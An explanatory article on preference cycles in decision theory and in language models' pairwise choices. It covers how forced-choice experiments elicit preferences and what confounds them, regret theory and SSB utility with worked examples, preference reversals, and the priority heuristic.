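# Intransitive preference models and the consistency of AI agents' pairwise choices

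## Pairwise choices, preference orders and cycles

An agent has a preference cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose, usually assumes that agents have no such cycles, because it describes an agent by a ranking of its options and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Some psychologists and economists have nevertheless proposed theories in which people's preferences form cycles. More recently, researchers have looked for preference cycles in large language models, the text-predicting systems on which most current AI agents run.

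Suppose an agent must choose between two tasks at a time. Given alphabetising a list of words and writing crossword clues, it always picks the alphabetising. Given the clues and a batch of temperature conversions, it always picks the clues, and given the conversions and the alphabetising, it always picks the conversions. No ranking of the three tasks fits these choices, because the agent rejects whichever task is ranked first in favour of one of the others. The agent therefore cannot be giving each task a fixed score and picking the higher one. This cycle of choices rules out little else. For instance, the agent may compare each pair of tasks on a different feature, or it may simply pick whichever task comes first in the prompt.

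Real models produce such loops. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, which of two people a runaway car should hit. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The model was choosing between imaginary victims rather than pieces of work, but the logical problem is the same.

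### Preference relations

The basic notion is weak preference. Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B. The other definitions, which follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), build on it:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- Indifference, A ~ B: both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold.
- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so that the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
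- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. (The same then goes for strict preference.)

A utility function u assigns a number to each option, and it represents the agent's preferences if, for all options A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

Indifference differs from having no view. An agent has incomplete preferences if it finds neither of two outcomes at least as good as the other. In the encyclopedia's example, it is questionable whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Whether preferences can be incomplete depends on what one takes a preference to be. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat it as a judgement that explains choice, and an agent can lack such a judgement. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, and the agent has to choose, its preferences are automatically complete.

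Nearly all experiments on AI systems force the agent to pick one of two options. Forced choices can reveal violations of transitivity but not of completeness, because the agent cannot leave the options unranked. Chawla and colleagues observe that language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. But their procedure discards any answer that names neither option, which excludes the outright refusals where one would look for incompleteness.

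### Why a cycle leaves no utility function

For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Theory of Choice* prove this by letting u(A) be the number of options that A is at least as good as, counting A itself.

| Preferences | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | Do the numbers represent them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
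| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| A ~ B, A ≻ C, B ≻ C | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | 2 | 2 | 2 | No: equal numbers would mean indifference |

In general, the counts fall in the same order as the preferences. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is at least as high as B's. If A ≽ B fails, then B ≻ A by completeness. B's count then includes everything in A's count plus B itself, which A's count leaves out, so B's count is higher. Conversely, preferences that match a set of real numbers must be complete and transitive, because any two real numbers are comparable and "at least as large as" is a transitive relation.

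No other way of counting would fix the failure in the last row, because any utility function for the cycle would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) larger than itself. Transitivity can also fail without a full cycle, as when an agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but strictly prefers A to C. A forced choice between two options conceals this case because the agent cannot answer "indifferent".

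If ties are impossible, the three pairwise choices among three options have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. Six of these each match one of the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. An agent that made every choice by flipping a fair coin would therefore produce a cycle one time in four. For this reason, a cycle observed when each pair is presented only once is weak evidence about the agent's preferences.

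### Rankings and expected utility

The numbers in the table show only the order of preference. Any numbers in the same order represent the same preferences equally well, so 3, 2, 1 could be replaced with 100, 2, 1. This makes averaging them meaningless. For example, if one gamble gives even chances of outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the ranking of the outcomes the same but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

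Under expected utility theory, an agent prefers the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average utility. This requires utilities whose differences are meaningful. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such utilities from preferences over lotteries. If an agent is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the agent's utility scale. Their theorem assumes completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, when B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into two options leaves their order unchanged.

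An agent can rank its options consistently and still violate Independence. In a well-known example due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing, but also prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66-in-100 chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so under Independence the two preferences should agree. These preferences violate Independence without forming a cycle, and an agent that holds them could still rank all four gambles without contradiction. A cycle therefore shows that an agent is not maximising expected utility, but an agent without cycles may also fail to maximise it.

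Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires even transitivity. Larry Temkin has argued that the feature that matters may depend on which options are being compared. One might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and there is no evident reason why the three verdicts should be transitive. John Broome replies that an option, once fully described, cannot become better or worse merely because of what it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the agent sees the car, the description of the car should include that. But with enough redescription, no set of choices would ever count as a cycle, which is a problem for experimenters. Tests on language models avoid this problem by fixing the text of each option and treating it as the same option wherever it occurs. A more practical defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable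 to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with and less money.

### Obtaining pairwise choices from a language model

Researchers usually elicit pairwise choices with a forced-choice prompt. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models two questions from Quora and asked which one the model would prefer to answer. The model had to write A or B on the first line, followed by its answer to the chosen question.

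One such reply is weak evidence of a model's preference, because a language model's output is partly random. At each step the model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities. At 1.0, which Wang and colleagues used, the procedure uses the probabilities unchanged; near zero, it almost always draws the most likely token. The same prompt may therefore yield A one time and B the next, so an experimenter wants to know the probability of each.

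Researchers can estimate the probability that a model chooses one option over another by asking it many times and taking the share of answers that go to each option. Chawla and colleagues took fifty items in each of four domains, which makes 1,225 pairs per domain. They presented every pair to each model in four wordings and in both orders, and sampled each combination repeatedly. They labelled the options with randomly drawn letters, in case a model favoured a particular letter, and where a model reasoned before answering, they recorded only its final choice. The estimate is rough when samples are few. With twenty independent answers and a true probability of one half, the standard error is about 0.11.

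Researchers can also read a model's choice probabilities directly from a single query, which avoids sampling error. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked models which of two situations was morally worse and instructed them to reply with a single digit. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" just before the model would have produced that digit, then rescaled the pair to sum to one. On average the two digits held at least 98% of the total probability in every model, so the rescaling discarded little. The technique comes from an earlier transitivity test by Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*.

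Anthropic does not expose these probabilities for its Claude models, so Wasson and colleagues had to leave those models out. The digit also comes before any reasoning, and all five models in the study ran with reasoning switched off. Models sometimes reach different conclusions when they reason before answering. Since AI agents now generally reason before they act, repeated sampling of the final answer seems to be a closer measure of what an agent would do, although it is noisier and more expensive.

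Both methods are vulnerable to position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The bias can be very large. On a set of occupational tasks, Wang and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, favoured the first option over the second by a factor of 257. Position bias can also create cycles. If A comes before B in one prompt, B before C in another, and C before A in a third, a model that always takes the first option will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, whatever the options are. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, which removes the bias on average but not from any single pair. For a model that looks only at position, three randomly ordered choices are equivalent to three coin flips, and a quarter of such triples form cycles. Presenting every pair in both orders is safer.

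### Stated choices and choices the model carries out

A model can state a preference without facing any consequence. Wang and colleagues consider this a weakness of most earlier work, so they required their models to perform the task or answer the question they had picked. To save money, they cut off the output for long occupational tasks after 300 tokens, without warning the model beforehand. They compare the design to experiments in which people receive what they choose, with the work itself as the stake. This assumes that work is a stake for a language model in something like the way money is for a person. Still, the design ties the choice to an action, unlike a question about runaway cars.

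In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted a utility to each task from the choices. The utilities depended on the persona the model adopted. When a prompt made the model play an evil character, its utilities had a slight negative correlation (−0.146) with those of the default assistant. Such experiments therefore measure the preferences of a model together with its instructions, so a loop pieced together from choices under different personas would not be a cycle in any one agent's preferences.

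A ranking that fits a model's choices may be a poor predictor of how hard the model works. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences among entities were consistent and predicted the advice the models gave, but the effect of these preferences on performance was much less clear. On a question-answering benchmark, two models were slightly more accurate when preferred entities were involved, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. On complex agentic tasks, the researchers found no evidence of an effect.

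In all this work, "preference" means a disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang and colleagues use the word descriptively and take no position on whether models have experiences. Chawla and colleagues mean only that a model behaves as if it had an ordering, whatever goes on inside it. A cycle in these preferences is a pattern of behaviour and doesn't show whether the agent feels drawn to anything.

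A cycle in an agent's choices can be explained in different ways. The agent's preferences may themselves be cyclic, as several theories of human choice allow, or the agent may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Which model of choice fits AI agents best is an empirical question. Answering it requires accounting for noise, because random choice can create cycles that are absent from the preferences and hide cycles that are present. Transitivity also has to be redefined when choices are probabilistic. The answers matter for AI safety, where many arguments treat a capable agent as a maximiser of expected utility. This treatment requires the agent's preferences to be complete and transitive and to meet further conditions, and it is not obvious how many of these assumptions are justified.

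## Regret theory and the cycles it predicts

In regret theory, an agent choosing between gambles compares what it gets with what the other gamble would have given it. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed the theory in 1982 to account for departures from expected utility theory, and Bell (1982) independently arrived at the same idea in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Bell suggested that money alone does not fully describe what a gambler receives. Someone who finds out that the other gamble would have paid more may feel regret, and may accept a lower average payoff to avoid that feeling. The value of an outcome then depends on the alternative, so a gamble has no fixed score across choices.

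### The formula

The theory describes each option by what it pays in every state of the world, where the states are mutually exclusive ways things could turn out, such as the faces of a die. Suppose that state s has probability p(s), and that in this state option A pays a(s) and option B pays b(s). The agent prefers A to B exactly when

Σ p(s) · Q(u(a(s)) − u(b(s))) > 0,

where the sum runs over all states.

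The function u gives the utility of each outcome, so the difference inside the brackets measures how much better A does than B in that state. Q converts this difference into a weight for or against A. It increases with the difference and satisfies Q(−d) = −Q(d), so beating B by some margin counts for A exactly as much as losing to B by that margin counts against it. Without this condition, the verdict could depend on which option was written first. Q is also convex for positive d, meaning it gets steeper as the difference grows, so one difference of 2 outweighs two differences of 1. If Q(d) = d² for positive d, for example, the total weights are 4 and 2. Economists call this property regret aversion. The formula doesn't require the agent to feel anything, so one can apply it to a machine simply as a rule of comparison.

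If Q is linear, say Q(d) = kd with k positive, the sum becomes k times the difference between the expected utilities of A and B. The agent then maximises expected utility, and its preferences cannot cycle. The two theories therefore differ only when Q is nonlinear.

Curvature has no effect when both outcomes are certain. The sum has a single term, Q(u(a) − u(b)), which is positive whenever u(a) exceeds u(b). The agent therefore ranks sure outcomes by their utility. This version of regret theory cannot explain the loop that Chawla and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b's choices between victims of a runaway car, because those options involved no gamble.

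Regret aversion can produce the choices in Allais's example. Suppose an agent has u equal to money and Q(d) = d² for positive d, and separate draws settle the two gambles. The agent prefers the sure $2,400 to the gamble with a one-in-100 chance of nothing, because 0.01 × 2,400² is far more than 0.33 × 100². It also prefers 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400, by a smaller margin. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, show that explaining a similar pair of choices requires Q, like d², to give one large difference more weight than the same difference split in two.

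### A cycle among three gambles with the same payoffs

Consider three gambles that depend on the same draw, with three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Let u be the payoff itself, and let Q(d) be d² with the sign of d. Leaving out the common factor of one third, the three comparisons are:

- X over Y: Q(1 − 2) + Q(2 − 3) + Q(3 − 1) = −1 − 1 + 4 = +2
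- Y over Z: Q(2 − 3) + Q(3 − 1) + Q(1 − 2) = −1 + 4 − 1 = +2
- Z over X: Q(3 − 1) + Q(1 − 2) + Q(2 − 3) = 4 − 1 − 1 = +2

The agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In each comparison, the preferred gamble loses by 1 in two states and wins by 2 in the third, and the squared win (4) outweighs the two squared losses (2 in total). The agent applies the same rule and utility function to every pair, so the cycle doesn't come from noise or a change of mind.

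Yet each of the three gambles pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent among them whatever its attitude to risk. The regret-averse agent will even choose a gamble with a strictly worse distribution of payoffs. If 0.1 is added to every payoff of Y, the agent still prefers X, by 1.9² − 2 × 1.1² = 1.19.

The direction of the cycle depends on the curvature of Q. If Q were concave for positive d, small differences would matter relatively more and the cycle would run the other way. In the extreme case, the agent just counts the states in which each gamble wins. Y then beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z, each by two states to one, as in Condorcet's voting paradox with states in place of voters.

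A rule for choosing between two options does not determine what such an agent picks when X, Y and Z are all available. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend the theory to larger sets of options and argue that, under their extension, an agent with cyclic pairwise preferences is not exploited by a money pump.

### Why the pairing of outcomes matters

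X beats Y only because X's payoff of 3 falls in the state where Y pays 1. Keep X as it is, and line up the other gamble's payoffs differently:

| Payoffs of the other gamble in states 1, 2, 3 | Score of X against it |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | +2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −2 |

Every row has the same probabilities and payoffs. If a separate draw decides each gamble, all nine payoff pairs are equally likely, so the wins and losses cancel and the score is again 0.

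Regret theory therefore makes no prediction about two gambles until someone specifies how likely each combination of their outcomes is. A prompt that lists only each gamble's payoffs and probabilities, such as "a 30% chance of $18 or a 60% chance of $8", leaves this out. The reader could imagine one die roll that settles both gambles or a separate roll for each, and the theory may predict a different choice in each case. To test regret theory on a language model, an experimenter has to either tie both gambles to the same event and state what each pays in every case, or state that the draws are independent. A model that shows no cycles on prompts without this information might still show them on prompts that include it.

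### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

For independent gambles, the agent can compare every possible payoff of one with every possible payoff of the other. If the first gamble pays x(i) with probability p(i), and the second pays y(j) with probability q(j), the agent prefers the first when

Σ Σ p(i) · q(j) · φ(x(i), y(j)) > 0,

where the double sum runs over all pairs of payoffs. This is the form of skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, a theory that the mathematician Peter Fishburn published in 1982. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). "Bilinear" means that the total is linear in the probabilities of each gamble when one holds the other gamble fixed.

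Setting φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) gives expected utility, and φ(x, y) = Q(u(x) − u(y)) gives regret theory for independent gambles. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, treat SSB utility and regret theory as special cases of a general model that adds up skew-symmetric comparisons state by state. In the general model, options need not have values of their own, but each state still contributes separately to the total, so a payoff in one state cannot change how much a payoff in another state counts.

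Under SSB utility, an agent is always indifferent between two gambles with the same distribution, so X, Y and Z no longer form a cycle. Other independent gambles can still form one. Suppose one gamble has a 45% chance of paying 2, another has a 22% chance of paying 3, and both pay 0 otherwise. With the same signed-square Q, a sure 1 beats the chance of 2 (by 0.10), the chance of 2 beats the chance of 3 (by about 0.22), and the chance of 3 beats the sure 1 (by 0.10).

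Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan identify the one family of regret functions that rules out such cycles for independent gambles. In it, Q(d) is proportional to aᵈ − a⁻ᵈ for some constant a greater than 1, with the straight line of expected utility as a limiting case. Each gamble then has its own score, the expected value of aᵘ divided by the expected value of a⁻ᵘ. An agent with such a regret function can be regret-averse, and so make Allais's choices, without cycling over independent gambles.

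Fishburn's theory is more permissive than regret theory, because φ can be any skew-symmetric function of two outcomes. φ can even favour A over B, B over C and C over A when all three are certain. The theory could therefore fit a loop among sure options, such as the victims in the runaway-car question, but only if φ is chosen to contain that loop. Regret theory derives its cycles from a general property of Q, so an experimenter can use that property to predict where cycles should occur and in which direction.

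### When regret-based preferences are transitive

*Transitive regret* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2011) proves that replacing the probability-weighted sum of regrets with a more flexible rule does not eliminate the cycles unless the preferences reduce to expected utility. In the paper's definition of regret-based preferences, a function ψ(x, y) measures how the agent feels about getting x when it could have had y, and the agent can evaluate the resulting list of feelings and probabilities by any continuous function V. The agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when V of this list is at least zero. Under this definition, complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic preferences are regret-based if and only if they are expected-utility preferences.

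The three gambles above illustrate the first step of the proof. Comparing X with Y gives payoff differences of −1, −1 and +2, each with probability one third, and comparing Y with Z or Z with X gives the same differences. V therefore has the same value in all three comparisons. If that value is positive or zero, X is at least as good as Y, Y as Z and Z as X, so transitivity makes all three equally good. If it is negative, completeness yields a strict cycle in the opposite direction, which transitivity forbids. A transitive regret-based agent must therefore be indifferent among X, Y and Z. Extending this reasoning to other rearrangements and to unequal probabilities shows that the agent must be indifferent between any two options with the same distribution. In the additive version of the theory, indifference among all such rearranged triples implies that ψ(x, z) equals ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z), which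 rules out regret aversion.

The published statement of this first step omitted completeness, and Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, showed that the step fails without it. One of their counterexamples sets V to −1 everywhere, so the agent finds no option at least as good as any other, and its preferences are transitive only because there is nothing for transitivity to apply to. Bikhchandani and Segal's *Errata* added the missing assumptions, but its notion of continuity, as they acknowledge, amounts to assuming the step's conclusion. Bikhchandani and Segal (2024), in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, then proved the step from a weaker notion of continuity. The main theorem still holds because it already assumed completeness.

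The theorem concerns options whose outcomes the agent compares state by state, and it does not extend to independent gambles. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, point out that gamblers who lose at roulette are unlikely to compare the loss with each roll of the dice in a craps game they didn't watch, and more likely to regret not having played craps at all. If an agent's regret comes from comparing an outcome with the other gamble as a whole, its preferences can be transitive and still violate expected utility.

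*Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021) proves that, in the additive theory with shared states, any agent that departs from expected utility has cycles close to every gamble, and also cycles among gambles arbitrarily far apart. Giving three gambles such as X, Y and Z only a small probability of being played produces a nearby cycle. All three options pay the same amount in the remaining states, which adds Q(0) = 0 to every comparison, so the cycle survives however small that probability is.

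Regret theory still requires some consistency. *Regret theory under fear of the unknown* (2021) restates a set of axioms for the theory in which a weaker condition, d-transitivity, replaces transitivity. If A dominates B, meaning that A is at least as good as B in every state, and the agent finds B at least as good as C, then it also finds A at least as good as C.

### Preference reversal as a cycle

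The main evidence that first drew attention to regret cycles came from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets in which the P-bet had the higher probability of winning and the $-bet offered the larger prize. People who chose the P-bet often later bid more for the $-bet when they priced each bet separately. The opposite reversal is much less common.

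Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, explain how this reversal becomes a cycle. Suppose the person honestly prices each bet at the sure sum they find exactly as good as the bet. Then, for any sure sum between the two prices, the person prefers the $-bet to the sum, the sum to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet.

One of the triples in their experiment had these payoffs:

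| | State 1 (probability 0.3) | State 2 (0.3) | State 3 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| P-bet | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sure sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A regret-averse agent can show the full preference cycle. With the slightly risk-averse utility function u(x) = x^0.8 and the signed-square Q, the P-bet beats the $-bet by 1.39, the $-bet beats the sure sum by 8.55, and the sure sum beats the P-bet by 0.65. This agent would price the $-bet at about 5.65, above the sure 4, and the P-bet at about 3.79, below it, yet would choose the P-bet over the $-bet.

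The cycle comes from the payoffs in state 2. When the agent compares the two bets directly, it faces one large gap in that state, 8 against 0. When it compares each bet with the sure sum, that gap splits into two smaller ones, 8 against 4 and 4 against 0, which together count for less. The cycle also depends on how the bets' payoffs are paired. If separate draws settled the $-bet and the P-bet, the same agent would prefer the $-bet to the P-bet, and the cycle would disappear.

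Regret theory also excludes the opposite cycle. Within each state, the three comparisons around the predicted cycle add up to the weight of the largest payoff gap minus the weights of the two smaller gaps that make it up, whichever option pays most. Regret aversion makes this sum positive if the three payoffs differ, and it is zero if two of them are equal. The three scores in the predicted direction therefore have a positive total. In the opposite cycle none of them could be positive, so that cycle is impossible. The predicted cycle is possible but not guaranteed, because a regret-averse agent may also rank the three options consistently. For a group of agents, the theory predicts more cycles in one direction than in the other, which is more specific than predicting that cycles will occur.

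Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that the effect carries over to large stakes. They find it plausible that a gap of 8 should weigh much more than two gaps of 4, but less plausible that a gap of 8,000 should weigh much more than two gaps of 4,000. If the extra weight on large gaps fades as stakes rise, cycles in small laboratory gambles are weak evidence about decisions such as buying a house.

### Pricing and choosing as different tasks

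Inferring a cycle from a reversal assumes that prices reflect preferences. Slovic and Lichtenstein reject this assumption. In their 1971 paper, they suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downward for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The size of the prize therefore dominates the prices but not the choices, which raises the price of the $-bet. In *Preference reversals* (1983), they developed this into the view that people use different mental processes for the two tasks, so no single system of preferences, cyclic or otherwise, underlies the answers. Psychologists describe the reversal as a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should yield the same one.

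The two accounts make different predictions about a choice that the original experiments did not include. Suppose someone prices the $-bet at 5.65 and is then offered a choice between the bet and a sure 4. If regret explains the reversal, the person takes the bet. If the price was inflated, the person may well take the 4, in which case the price does not match the person's choices, but the choices do not form a cycle. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, conclude that inflated prices for long shots are the primary cause of the reversals and that intransitivity cannot adequately explain them.

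Economists raised a different objection to the prices. In many of the experiments, people named the lowest price at which they would sell a bet. A random device then generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as their price, they received it, and otherwise they played the bet. An expected-utility maximiser does best by naming the bet's true value. But as Loomes and colleagues explain, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1987 that naming the true value may not be best for agents that violate Independence. Such an agent could have a transitive ranking of bets and still name prices that order them differently.

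Loomes and colleagues responded by removing prices. They asked only for pairwise choices among two bets and a sure sum, and still found cycles mainly in the direction that regret theory predicts. Inflated prices could nonetheless be the larger cause of the classic reversal, since a person can overprice long shots and also have cyclic preferences. A gap between an agent's stated prices and its choices is therefore poor evidence of a cycle. Likewise, a language model that rates one option higher but picks the other may just be handling the two kinds of question differently.

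## The priority heuristic and other attribute-by-attribute rules

An agent that compares options one attribute at a time can have cyclic preferences without comparing states or feeling regret. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a simple rule of this kind, the lexicographic semiorder. The agent starts with the attribute it considers most important. If the options differ on that attribute by more than some threshold, it picks the better one. Otherwise it ignores the difference and moves on to the next attribute.

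Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer picks the brighter of two applicants only if their IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose three people apply:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 120 | 6 |
| Bob | 123 | 4 |
| Cal | 126 | 2 |

Ann beats Bob and Bob beats Cal on experience, because the IQ gap in each pair is only 3 points. Cal beats Ann on intelligence, because their IQ gap is 6 points.

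"Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. Dictionary order never produces a cycle because being the same is a transitive relation. Being too close to call isn't transitive, since Ann is too close to Bob and Bob is too close to Cal, but Ann is not too close to Cal. The cycle therefore comes from the threshold, not from taking attributes in order.

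### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a rule of this type for gambles, with the order of attributes and the thresholds fixed in advance. For two gambles that each have two possible payoffs, none of them negative, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain in either gamble, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
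2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

In step 1 the agent rounds one tenth of the largest gain to the nearest "prominent" number (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on), so a largest gain of $190 gives a threshold of $20.

The order in which the heuristic compares attributes is based partly on earlier research and partly on a small experiment. Brandstätter and colleagues gave 41 students four pairs of gambles with equal minimum gains. In each pair, one gamble offered a more likely prize and the other a larger one. On average, 81% of the students chose the more likely prize, so the heuristic compares probability before maximum gain. Its thresholds of one tenth come from the base-ten number system, and it has no parameters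 to fit to people's choices.

The heuristic reproduces the choices in Allais's example. The agent chooses the sure $2,400 at step 1 because the alternative might pay nothing. In the pair without a sure sum, both minimum gains are zero and their probabilities differ by only one percentage point, so the agent chooses the larger prize.

It also produces a cycle among five gambles that Tversky designed. Each pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

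| Gamble | Probability of winning | Prize | Expected value | Gambles it beats under the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 | B, C |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 | C, D |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 | D, E |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 | E, A |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 | A, B |

All the minimum gains are zero, so step 1 never settles the choice. Neighbouring gambles differ in probability by 1/24, or about 4 percentage points, and gambles two places apart by about 8. Both gaps are below the threshold, so the agent chooses the gamble with the larger prize. Gambles three or four places apart differ by at least 12.5 points, so it chooses the one with the higher probability of winning. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A.

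In these preferences, every gamble beats two others and loses to two, so five of the ten possible triples form cycles, the maximum for five options. An agent that maximised expected value would always choose the gamble with the likelier prize. The heuristic agent instead gives up between 6 and 13 cents of expected value whenever it chooses between neighbours. Over the four steps from E to A it gives up 37.5 cents in total, yet it chooses E when it compares A with E directly.

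In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) calculate that any probability threshold between about 5 and 17 percentage points yields a cycle. With a low enough threshold, the agent ranks the gambles by probability, and with a high enough one, it ranks them by prize.

### Tversky's experiments

Tversky wanted to know whether anyone could be reliably intransitive, not whether people in general are. He showed each gamble on a card, with the prize written as a number and the probability shown by the size of a black sector on a disc. This made prizes easier to compare than probabilities and kept people from calculating expected values exactly.

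Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, where they chose three times between each pair of neighbours and between A and E. Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the gamble with the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually chose E over A. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each of the ten pairs 20 times in all, among filler gambles that made earlier answers harder to remember. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

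Six of the eight people made intransitive majority choices, and every violation was in the predicted direction. One person took A over B in 75% of trials, B over C in 85%, C over D in 80% and D over E in 85%, but A over E in only 15%. Tversky judged the violations statistically significant for five people. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered the data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was still lacking.

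The selection doesn't invalidate the result for any one person, because the main sessions collected new choices. But it means the experiment cannot show how common such cycles are.

One participant described the rule almost exactly. He said he chose the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. After Tversky explained transitivity, the participants were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

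In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that intellectual ability should matter most. Fifteen students passed a preliminary test and then judged profiles that he had spaced according to their apparent thresholds. Cycles made up 31% of their triples, compared with 20% under the best-fitting transitive probabilities and 30% under the semiorder.

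Attribute-by-attribute rules can therefore produce cycles among sure options, which regret theory in its usual form cannot do. They could explain gpt-oss-20b's cycle in the runaway-car question, but that cycle doesn't show that the model used a threshold.

### How well the heuristic predicts choices

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 choice problems from four earlier studies, and it predicted the majority choice in 87% of them. More complex theories did worse: security-potential/aspiration theory reached 79%, cumulative prospect theory 77%, and Birnbaum's transfer-of-attention-exchange model 69%. All three weight outcomes by some function of their probabilities and add up the results.

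The comparison favours the heuristic partly because each rival had to use parameter values estimated from a different set of problems. When the researchers fitted cumulative prospect theory to the problems it had to predict, it scored 87%, 91% and 99% on the three largest sets, against 87%, 89% and 85% for the heuristic. They discount these figures because a model with five adjustable parameters can fit noise. That objection is reasonable, but the poor performance of parameters estimated from other problems may also mean that parameters differ between groups of people.

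They also checked whether people go through the steps in sequence. If so, choices that require all three steps should take longer than choices that stop at the first. In an experiment with 121 students, the median time for two-outcome gambles was 10.1 seconds for three-step choices and 9.3 seconds for one-step choices. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and other theories could explain it if the three-step problems were harder.

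The heuristic fails when one gamble is much better than the other. Given a 74% chance of 88 or an 86% chance of 19, it selects the 19 because its probability is 12 points higher. Most people take the 88. On another 450 problems, the heuristic's accuracy fell to little more than half among the quarter with the most unequal expected values. Among the quarter with the most nearly equal values, it beat every rival by at least 16 percentage points. Brandstätter and colleagues conclude that it describes difficult choices, where neither expected value is more than about twice the other. But people then need a way to recognise a difficult choice. They could estimate expected values, the kind of calculation the heuristic was supposed to replace, or they could scan for one overwhelming advantage, which adds a step the heuristic doesn't specify.

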